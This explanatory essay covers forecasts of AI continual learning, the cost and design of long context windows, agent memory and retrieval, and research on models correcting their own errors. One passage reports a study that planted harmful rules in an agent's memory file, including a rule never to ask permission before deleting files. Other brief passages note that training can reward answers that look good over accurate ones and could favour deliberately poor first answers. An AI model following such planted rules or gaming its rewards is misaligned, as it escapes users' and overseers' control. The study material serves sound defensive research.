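In an essay published on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025, Patel wrote that his video editors improved by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, and that reinforcement learning was nothing like this. In reply, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that learning on the job matters but doubted that it needs a new kind of learning.

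Greenblatt guesses that human learning is quite similar to reinforcement learning. People notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. A model could do the same through reinforcement learning, using both outside feedback and its own judgment of the result. He thinks this currently works worse for models because they learn less from each update and check their own work less reliably. These are differences of degree, and models are improving on both.

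The checking has to be robust because training reinforces its errors. Suppose the accountant's model scores its tax forecasts partly on how tidy they look. Training on those scores will make the forecasts tidier and raise their scores, whether or not they become more accurate. METR's November results on judgment tasks suggest that the difference between judged and actual quality was still large in 2026.

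A difference of degree can also take a long time to close. If the amount of data a model needs halved every year, a 50,000-fold gap would take almost 16 years to disappear. But Greenblatt doesn't think models have to learn from as little data as people do. They can make up for slow learning with many practice environments, more compute, and lessons that one copy learns and all the others share.

He also gives a reason to expect that human-like efficiency will come late or require much more computing than a brain uses. He estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, and he wrote in 2025 that training runs would soon reach 10²⁷, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. If a model could learn as much as a person from the same data and computing, a run of that size would immediately produce something vastly more capable than any person.

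### Why the dates differ

These forecasts look further apart than they are, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecaster | Made in | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 (50%) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | End of 2028 (50%) |
| Khoja | October 2025 | A released model scores above 95% on the ten-part AGI test | End of 2028 (50%) |
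| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Developers overcome several weaknesses, including the lack of continual learning | About a decade |

Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, explained his disagreement in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He and Patel roughly agreed about the previous milestone. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices. Kokotajlo thought this roughly matched his own forecast that an AI would be better than any human programmer in early 2028.

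Patel allows about four more years for research at something like its normal pace, while Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up research so much that an advance otherwise due in 2032 arrives later in 2028. These dates imply research running at about five times its normal speed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* expects the first AI systems that match human researchers to be less sample-efficient than people and to rely heavily on what people have written about existing methods, but no such writing will exist for the new techniques these systems discover. It argues that data problems will slow AI-driven progress without preventing an intelligence explosion.

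Kokotajlo also expects crude versions to come first. Developers might train models on new data every week, and later every day, with a growing share of that data coming from real jobs, before they find a more elegant method. He had already moved his median for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028, partly because of improvements to his forecasting model and partly because AI agents were slightly worse than he had expected.

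Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that the remaining problems were "tractable, but they're still difficult". His ten-year estimate covers continual learning as well as greater intelligence, better handling of images and sound, and reliable use of computers. Continual learning could therefore arrive well before 2035 even if his estimate for the whole list is right.

Patel's views on continual learning have changed more than his 2032 date for it. In June 2025, he saw "no obvious way" to fit it into language models. In December 2025, he expected developers to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, with human-level learning perhaps another five to ten years away, which is consistent with 2032. By June 2026, he saw many ideas that ought to work, and he described a system that might exist by the end of 2027. A model would work alongside someone for a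 week, the person would give it a thumbs up or down, and the lessons from an approved week would go into the weights. This would fall well short of his standard for 2032, which is an AI video editor that understands his channel after six months as well as a human editor would. He attached no new probability to either date in his June or August 2026 essays.

In June 2026, OpenAI released a memory update for ChatGPT called Dreaming. Patel uses the same word for his speculative idea of a model that builds simulations of its work and changes its weights by practising in them. According to Turing Post, OpenAI's feature instead runs in the background, combining what ChatGPT knows about a user and keeping the result outside the model, which makes it an improved form of notes.

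80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reports that after scepticism in 2025, many experts suddenly began predicting in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent. Patel would still bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in June 2026.

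## Can a longer context window serve as memory?

The two views differ on whether a context window, supplemented by notes, could substitute for months of experience. The answer depends partly on the computing resources a long context needs, which rise steeply with its length, and partly on how well models use earlier text that is still in the window.

### Why long context is costly

In each attention layer, the model compares every token with every earlier one. A text of n tokens needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. A million tokens need about 500 billion comparisons in each layer.

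The model also does a fixed amount of work on each token, which makes up most of the computation in short texts. In a design like Llama 3 70B, this is roughly 140 billion operations per token. Attention adds about 2.6 million operations for each earlier token, so it exceeds the fixed work at around 53,000 tokens. By the millionth token, attention takes about 19 times as many operations as everything else.

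Memory is the other cost. The cache of keys and values grows with each token, by this amount:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value

The 2 is for the key and the value. A head is one of several comparisons that a layer runs in parallel, and the head size is how many numbers each key contains. With 80 layers, 8 heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. This is the same as the 320 kilobytes given earlier for Llama 3 70B, at 1,024 bytes to the kilobyte. A million tokens take 328 GB, more than twice the size of the model's 140 GB of weights.

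Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each user's text needs its own cache. A hundred users with a million tokens each would need almost 33 TB of cache. That figure would be eight times as large without an algorithmic advance that Llama 3 70B already uses. The model runs 64 comparisons in parallel in each layer, and each group of eight shares one set of keys and values.

Some of this cost shows up in prices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Input costs $10 per million tokens and output $50, but if a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges double for all its input and one and a half times as much for all its output. Reading 272,000 tokens therefore costs $2.72, and reading 900,000 costs $18. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges its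 standard rate across the whole million-token window of Claude Fable 5.2, so prices are only a rough guide to what long context costs a provider.

Providers also charge less for text they have processed recently, because they can store its keys and values and reuse them. GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.40 for cached input, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). Both rates double above 272,000 tokens. Processing 900,000 tokens would therefore cost $14.40 the first time and $0.72 at each later step that reuses them. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* page says the cache is stored for only 30 minutes or 12 hours, and *Agent Memory* (2026) notes that reuse fails across sessions because providers run short of memory and clear old caches. Resuming a project after a weekend would mean paying the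 full price again.

### Changing the attention layers

In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. In one version, it attends to only the most recent few thousand, so the layer can delete older keys and values, which saves memory as well as computation. Older information can still reach the current token indirectly, because each layer passes on what it gathered from its own stretch of text, but much of it may be lost.

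Another version quickly scores every earlier token, then fully compares the current token with only the 2,000 or so that score highest. For the millionth token, this cuts the number of full comparisons by a factor of about 500. It doesn't reduce the memory needed, because any earlier token might score well later and so must be kept. If a token that matters gets a low score, the layer won't use it.

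Layers with a fixed-size state go further by not storing separate keys and values at all. In a simple form, the layer keeps one matrix S and updates it with each new key k and value v:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

To look something up, the layer multiplies S by a query vector. With a head size of 128, S holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens contain. S stays that size however long the text becomes.

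The saving comes at the price of exact recall. Suppose all keys have length 1 and the query is the key of the first token. The layer gets back:

Sk₁ = v₁ + v₂(k₂·k₁) + v₃(k₃·k₁) + …

The first term is the right answer, and the others are interference. They vanish only if the other keys are at right angles to k₁, and a space of 128 dimensions has room for at most 128 directions that are all at right angles to one another, so after a million tokens the layer holds a blend. Newer designs let old content decay or overwrite it selectively, but they can't store unlimited detail in a fixed space. Developers can mix the two kinds of layer. If 60 of the 80 layers in the example had a fixed-size state, the cache for a million tokens would shrink from 328 GB to about 82 GB, and the other 20 layers could still look up exact wording.

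### Changing what the model reads

The scaffold can also reduce the amount of text through compaction, in which the model writes a summary when the window fills up and continues from the summary. A project that produces 10 million tokens would need about ten compactions in a million-token window. If each one kept a given detail with probability 0.9, the detail would survive all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post, compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves, which someone debugging the same software a week later would want to know.

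Retrieval keeps old text outside the window and brings back only what seems relevant. Typically, the software turns each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the current question, and loads the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This limits the cost of each request, but it fails if the search misses the relevant passage. According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a widely used system called mem0 finds between 50% and 60% of the relevant records in its top five results on one test of long conversations. Other systems try to track changes over time. Zep records how facts change, and A-MEM detects when a new entry replaces an old one, which the accountant's model would need if her company moved its financial year.

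Retrieval also gets harder as the store grows. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which reliability fell as irrelevant sessions were added, well before the store was nearly full. This is a concern for any plan to keep everything and search it later.

Written notes help only if the model acts on them. *Nautilus Compass* argues that models systematically stop following retrieved notes over long sessions, even when the notes are in the context window.

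OpenAI now combines several of these methods. In Codex, its coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. This avoids repeatedly summarising a summary. If the model noted that a fix had failed but not why, it could look up the original test results. OpenAI released the feature as an experimental option in September 2026 and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

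A larger window wouldn't make these methods unnecessary. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a long context doesn't persist between sessions or let anyone control who can see or delete a particular memory. It also cites an experiment in which a modest context with retrieval beat a much longer one on many tasks. But that experiment used models from 2023 or early 2024, and models have since become much better at reading long texts.

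### Have windows kept growing?

Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. Its data end in June 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the longest window, at 10 million tokens. If that pace had continued from Scout's release in April 2025, the longest window would have reached about 2 billion tokens by November 2026.

The leading models fell far short of that. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have windows of about a million tokens, as does Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already offered 2 million in May 2024. *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026) reports that 0G Labs claims far more for its own model. Even if "memory" in that title means a context window, 120 times a million tokens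 would be well below Epoch's trend.

The limit on context length seems to be mainly economic. In March 2024, Anthropic said its Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, but it initially offered only 200,000, as the programmer Simon Willison has noted. Google DeepMind built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but chose not to release it because of the cost, according to Epoch AI.

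The advertised length can also be very misleading. Epoch estimated the input length at which each model still answered 80% of questions correctly on two long-context benchmarks. That length was 464 tokens for Scout, which has a 10-million-token window, and about 877,000 for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch reported that the best models' usable length had risen more than 250-fold in nine months. This figure is less reliable than the window sizes because the estimates fluctuate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate was about 123,000 tokens in March 2025 and 14,000 in April. Still, usable length has clearly improved since 2024, while the advertised maximum has hardly changed.

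Users may get less than either figure. In June 2026, some subscribers to Google's paid plans complained that Gemini chats forgot material long before reaching the promised million tokens (Simons, 2026, *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*). A chat product can pass the model much less text than the model can read.

### How much work fits in a window

Epoch AI has also converted tokens into working time. A model that records its screen twice a second, at 250 tokens an image, uses 500 tokens a second. At that rate, a million tokens last about half an hour and 10 million last about six hours. Ten billion last eight months if the model records day and night, or more than two and a half years if it records 40 hours a week.

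Text takes far less space. Epoch assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000 tokens' worth of words, which it rounds up to 100,000 a day, or about 35 million a year. GPT-6 Astra's maximum input would hold roughly nine days at that rate. At the 40,000 tokens a day used earlier for a new employee's first six months, it would hold 23 days.

Judging by the models of 2026, the screenshot estimate seems too pessimistic. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. At Epoch's rate of two screenshots a second, each task would use 1.2 million tokens, more than Astra's window holds. But computer-using agents usually take a new screenshot only after each action. At one 250-token screenshot every ten seconds, a million tokens would last about 11 hours. Detailed screens need more tokens, as Epoch acknowledges, so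 the real figure could be a few hours.

The text estimate matches recent results better. At 100,000 tokens a day, a working week is half a million tokens, which fits in a current window, and METR has found that models can now complete tasks that take a person about a week. This is only a loose check, because a model may need many more or many fewer tokens than a person for the same task, and its scaffold may compact them. But even on the most generous of these estimates, today's windows hold days or weeks of experience, and a model would need notes, retrieval or a larger window to cover months.

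### Finding planted text

GPT-6 Astra does very well on MRCR, OpenAI's main test of long context. The test hides eight nearly identical requests in a very long conversation, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and asks the model to reproduce the answer to a particular one, so the model has to tell the requests apart and keep track of their order. OpenAI published the scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in its launch post, and CodingFleet reproduces OpenAI's earlier scores.

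| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

These results show that when a question specifies what to find, Astra rarely has the problems that led *Always-On Agents* (2026) to call the context window unreliable. The paper cites older research, from 2023 and 2024, in which models overlooked material in the middle of long texts and had a much shorter effective range than advertised.

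A model could score 100% when asked directly for a fact and still fail on tasks where nobody mentions the fact it needs, as often happens at work. In the simplest planted-fact tests, the question even shares words with the hidden fact. Chroma contrasts this with ordinary use, where a model has to understand ambiguous material. If someone asks the accountant's model when the financial year starts, it only has to find the line about April. For a tax forecast, it also has to work out that the start of the year matters and check whether a later message changed it.

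Some evidence suggests that a model can get better at finding passages in a long context while getting worse at reasoning over it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found GPT-6 Astra worse than its predecessor at long-context reasoning, although its MRCR score had risen sharply. Later models may have improved on this. Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon scores 95.2% on GraphWalks with 256,000 to a million tokens. In that test, the context window is filled with a list of connections between points, and the model must follow them, so the answer depends on many separate lines. This is harder than finding one passage, but the instructions still specify exactly which connections to follow.

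### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

How a scaffold handles old context can affect results as much as the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, without instructions. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the organisation behind the test published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%, both with the same weights.

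According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra got the lower score with the Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. It got the higher score with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

The headline scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, the 62.7% from Astra's maximum and the 99.9% from a lower one. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison.

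| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal reasoning effort, the gap between the Provider Adapter and Standard harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 percentage points. Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard one by 34 points. In games that both harnesses solved at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast, probably because the model didn't have to work out the game again before every move.

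OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced this cut-off with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

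Neither comparison isolates the effect of retained reasoning, because compaction changed too. OpenAI also trains its models to work with both features, so the Standard harness is less like the conditions they were trained in. Astra's notes might have been good enough if OpenAI had trained it to rely on them. Separating these causes would require turning on each setting alone, then training a model for the notes-only set-up.

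Even so, the results are good evidence for in-context learning over short periods. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. So a model that needed vastly more training data than a person could still learn a new game from less experience. But the rules of these games never change by chance, their goals are fixed, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Context can also support learning a game within a session much more easily than learning a job over six months.

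### What a model would do differently

A model with reliable long-context memory could continue a project across sessions. The accountant could ask in June for the same report as in March, "but without the part the board disliked", and the model would find the March report and the board's comments. She would no longer have to repeat instructions about her company's financial year or her preferred format. In a software project, the model could avoid retrying a fix that had already failed because it would still have the test results.

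A model that used a long context window as memory would also keep its mistakes. Epoch AI notes that models can give too much weight to old mistakes in a long conversation, so users prefer to start a new chat. On Vending-Bench, where a model runs a small vending-machine business, models have gone off track and lost large sums well before their windows were full. Starting a new chat removes a mistake that exists only in the window, but if the model has saved a wrong rule to its notes, the new chat will load it.

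Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *VerificAgent*, tested how much such notes help and how much harm the wrong ones do. At Microsoft, they gave two computer-using agents a set of expert-written facts and let them practise on 50 office tasks. After each attempt, another part of the system reviewed it and added lessons to a memory file. People then corrected the file, and the agents used the frozen version on new tasks in PowerPoint, Word and Excel, without any change to their weights.

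OpenAI's agent completed 9 of the 36 PowerPoint tasks (25%) without any of this help, 17 (47.2%) with the expert facts and its own lessons, and 19 (about 52%) after people had corrected the file. The first gain is large, but an unknown part of it came from the experts' facts. Human correction added only two tasks, which could easily be luck. The other agent, a smaller model from ByteDance, went from no successes in Excel to 40% with the corrected file, but there were only ten Excel tasks.

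Some of the lessons the agents had written down were wrong, including keyboard shortcuts that didn't work and misleading advice about dialogue boxes, and the agents planned around them. Nguyen and colleagues traced 39% of the failures by OpenAI's agent with its uncorrected file to gaps in the memory. After the correction, 61% of the remaining failures came from carrying out a correct plan badly, for instance by clicking in the wrong place. Better notes would prevent few of those failures, which supports Patel's argument that written advice can't replace practice for every skill. Both agents were weak by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors.

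False memories can also be planted deliberately. Nguyen and colleagues gave the system 60 instructions, each designed to leave a harmful rule in the memory file. Automatic filters stopped most of them, but 13 got through, including a rule never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. Human reviewers caught all 13.

That result depends on people reading the notes. Reviewers needed about 8.4 seconds per entry with AI assistance and 72 without it. Nguyen and colleagues expect a deployed assistant to produce thousands of entries a day. Even with AI assistance, one person would need seven hours to review 3,000 entries. Few companies would pay for that, so most notes would probably go unread unless another model checked them.

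### What would show that context is enough

Current tests of long-term memory mostly consist of questions about past conversations. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) puts a model's whole history with a user into the context window, dropping the oldest sessions if it doesn't fit, and asks questions that depend on that history. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compares a system that extracts facts from conversations with one that gives the model the complete text. Both designs can show which way of storing information works better, but not whether a model has become better at a job, because answering questions about the past is only a small part of most jobs.

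A more informative experiment would test the same model on the same tasks under two conditions. In the first, the model would have six months of records from the job, through whatever mix of context, notes and retrieval its developers preferred. In the second, a person who knew the job would give it only the passages each task needed. Let A and B be the model's scores in the first and second conditions, and let C be the score of an employee with six months' experience. Then B − A measures what the model loses because it can't find or use the right material in a long record, and C − B measures what it still lacks when given the right material.

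If B − A is large and C − B is small, better attention, retrieval and note-taking could close most of the gap. If C − B stays large, a longer window won't help much, and the case for changing the weights becomes stronger. The tasks would have to include rules that changed during the six months, and others that still apply in June even though nobody has mentioned them since January. Giving the model an equally long record from a different company would help show whether any improvement came from experience of this job or from extra examples of office work in general.

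Cost is also an obstacle. At Epoch's 100,000 tokens a day, a working year comes to about 23 million tokens. With the cache in the earlier example, that would take 7.5 TB of memory for one user. At GPT-6.2 Astra's long-context rate for cached input, each step would cost about $18, so an agent that took a thousand steps a day would cost $18,000 a day, not counting output. Either that price has to fall by a factor of 100 or more, or the model has to do nearly as well with a small, well-chosen part of the record.

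## Can a model find and correct its own errors?

Long-context memory preserves a model's mistakes along with its work, so it is much more useful if the model can find and fix them.

### Outside evidence and unaided review

Suppose the accountant's model adds up a year of invoices and compares the total with the bank's figure. The two differ by $900, so the model rechecks the invoices and finds one it counted twice. Evidence from outside the model prompted this correction, just as a failed software test or an error message could prompt one.

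Without the bank's figure, the model can only reread its work and judge whether anything is wrong, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. This is harder than checking against a known total because a misunderstanding that caused an error can also make the error look right on a second reading. Without a total to match, the model also can't confirm when the invoices are correct and should be left alone, so it may "correct" one that was right.

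Long tasks need both kinds of correction. For example, if the model puts a repair bill under the wrong heading, its total will still match the bank's, so comparing the totals won't reveal the error.

### How errors add up

A model with a 1% error rate per step completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. If it reviews each step, finds 80% of its errors and corrects 90% of those, it corrects 72% of all its errors. That leaves an error in 0.28% of steps and raises its chance of completing all 100 correctly to 0.9972¹⁰⁰, or about 76%.

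Review can also do harm. If the model spoils 0.5% of its correct steps as well, success falls back to about 46%. The error rate after review is:

e′ = e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)s

Here e is the original error rate, d is the share of errors the model notices, r is the share of those it repairs, and s is the share of correct steps it spoils. In this example, review stops being worthwhile when the model spoils more than about one correct step in 137. The limit is stricter for models that make fewer errors to begin with. If the original error rate were 0.1%, it would be about one in 1,400.

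### From prompting to training

When early models reviewed their own answers, they introduced more errors than they corrected. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

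Huang and colleagues found that some researchers who reported large gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. With the key, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, but random guessing could produce much of that gain. Each question has five options, so a model that was told its answer was wrong and guessed among the remaining options, up to twice, would fix half its errors and reach about 88%.

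*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) traced the weakness mainly to finding mistakes, which is d in the formula. Models could repair a mistake once someone showed them where it was.

Developers can train a model to correct itself, but the obvious methods work badly. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems before this training fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. Training it to imitate successful corrections raised the accuracy of its revised answers only to about 54%, partly because the model learned to change very little. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result, since a model can earn the full reward by getting the answer right the first time and then repeating it.

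Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages. They began by rewarding only the revised answer, while keeping the initial answers close to those of the original model. Then they rewarded both answers and added a bonus for the revision:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

The initial score r₁ and the revised score r₂ are each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. The model gains α for correcting a wrong answer and loses α for changing a right answer to a wrong one. This bonus could encourage the model to answer badly at first on purpose, but the accuracy of its initial answers rose to 60.0%, and revision raised it to 64.4%.

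Most of the improvement in revising came from spoiling fewer correct answers. The original model changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8% of all problems, while the trained model did so on 1.4%. The share of all problems where revision fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, and the trained model fixed just 14.5% of its wrong first answers. Revision helped more on a coding test, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6% without the model seeing the software's tests.

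### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, which developers train with RLVR to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, can correct themselves as they reason. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that these models find mistakes in written reasoning better than other models of similar or larger size, with near-perfect scores on some tasks. The 2023 finding is therefore out of date for at least some kinds of error.

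Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked why other models miss their own errors. The experiment put the same wrong statement, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model then continued. Tsui defined the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

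Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot for their own errors averaged 64.5%. These models often failed to fix errors in their own text even though they had the knowledge to do so. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, about the same as with its reasoning mode on.

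Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several common training datasets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical example in two datasets written by reasoning models contained 30 or more such words. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models miss errors in ordinary use, because Tsui planted the errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Every question in the main experiment contained an error, so the experiment couldn't measure how many right answers "Wait" would have led models to change to wrong ones.

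A model's internal activity may contain some information about an error that its output doesn't express. The UK's AISI took confident mistakes as a sign that AI systems lack "meta-awareness" of what they know. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity. Given one right and one wrong piece of reasoning, the classifier identified the wrong one about 95% of the time. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when they were wrong, almost as high as the 4.87 when they were right. The researchers could not use the internal signal to repair the errors, but a developer could perhaps use it to decide when a person should check the work.

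*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) also identifies detecting errors as the main bottleneck, in four fairly small open models. The models were also weak at repairing errors, solving fewer than 40% of the problems even when they had the error's location.

Reasoning models sometimes get better results by making fewer errors rather than by correcting more of them. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares how often reasoning models and ordinary models recover after a failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often. On two tests that combine images and text, they recovered about as often as ordinary models and did better mainly because they made fewer logical errors. On a test of pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often.

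The written reasoning is also an unreliable record of what a model corrected. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in the reasoning of several DeepSeek-R1 models. On school mathematics, the models left the error in the text but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error in the text in fewer than 6%. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that reasoning models reconsider their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, where reconsidering would probably help more.

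### When unaided review helps

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the older kind of experiment with five newer models. Review helped most on logical formulas, where the model has to find values that make a formula true. Finding them is hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula.

The table compares some of their results with Kumar and colleagues' results for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each figure is a share of all problems in the test.

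| Model and test | Right at first | Right after review | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The same model after training to self-correct | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Mistral Large, logical formulas | 34.6% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, difficult multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
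| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

A model that ignores its previous answer and just tries again provides a baseline for the last two columns. If it solves a certain problem with probability q, it goes from wrong to right with probability (1 − q)q and from right to wrong with probability q(1 − q). These are equal, so it should repair about as many answers as it spoils. The results for Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro look much like that, but on formulas Mistral repaired about 15 answers for each one it spoiled.

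Facts can also be easier to check than to produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a correct statement before they could supply the answer. A model reviewing its own work without outside help may therefore catch some factual errors. But when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer while often still accepting the old one as correct. Such a model might write the new tax rate in one report and still approve the outdated rate when checking another.

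### Errors that lead to more errors

The 37% calculation assumes that each step is as reliable as the last. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task in which the model looked up a number in a list at each turn and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced some of the model's past answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the task was no harder. Larger models handled a long, correct history better, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

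With reasoning on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. The errors may have had no effect because the models ignored them, without finding or fixing any.

A real task often doesn't allow this, because later steps need the earlier results. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them earlier. Across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy on problems about shapes fell by 37% on average. Gemini reasoned for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, so some reasoning doesn't always protect a model. Three small open models lost 10% to 42% of their accuracy after one planted mistake and 24% to 62% after five.

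Nam and colleagues also trained small models with RLVR on conversations that contained planted errors. Accuracy after earlier mistakes was 43% higher than with ordinary RLVR. But the models did not reliably become better at correcting themselves over several attempts, which is harder than ignoring a wrong answer because the model must solve a problem it has already failed to solve.

### Recovery during real work

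Agents, models that act through software tools, have a further difficulty because their errors can change things outside the conversation. If the accountant's model has already emailed a faulty invoice, fixing the spreadsheet doesn't undo the email.

*SecondChance* (2026) tests recovery in three simulated environments and counts correcting the error separately from recovering completely. Across all models, only 22 of 1,437 unaided runs ended in complete recovery, compared with 72 (5%) when the agents received a repair plan. Some of the errors may have been impossible to fix, which would lower these rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than the other models in one environment, recovering completely in 21% of runs unaided and 34% with a plan. Stronger models may therefore improve quickly, but most runs did not recover completely even with a good repair plan.

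Finishing the task is a poor measure of recovery. In another environment, 40 of the 84 runs that finished the task left the original error in place.

Reasoning models have no clear advantage in handling tool faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models with versions that lack reasoning training. Across 450 matched pairs of runs, the reasoning models noticed the fault 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and were no better at recovering. Their success at finding mistakes in written mathematics does not seem to carry over fully to faults in the software they use.

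### What METR's time horizons can tell us

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. A user who needs reliable work will care more about the horizon at 80% than at 50%. If a model has the same chance p of getting each step right and never repairs an error, Sinha and colleagues show that the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is about:

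H = ln(s) / ln(p)

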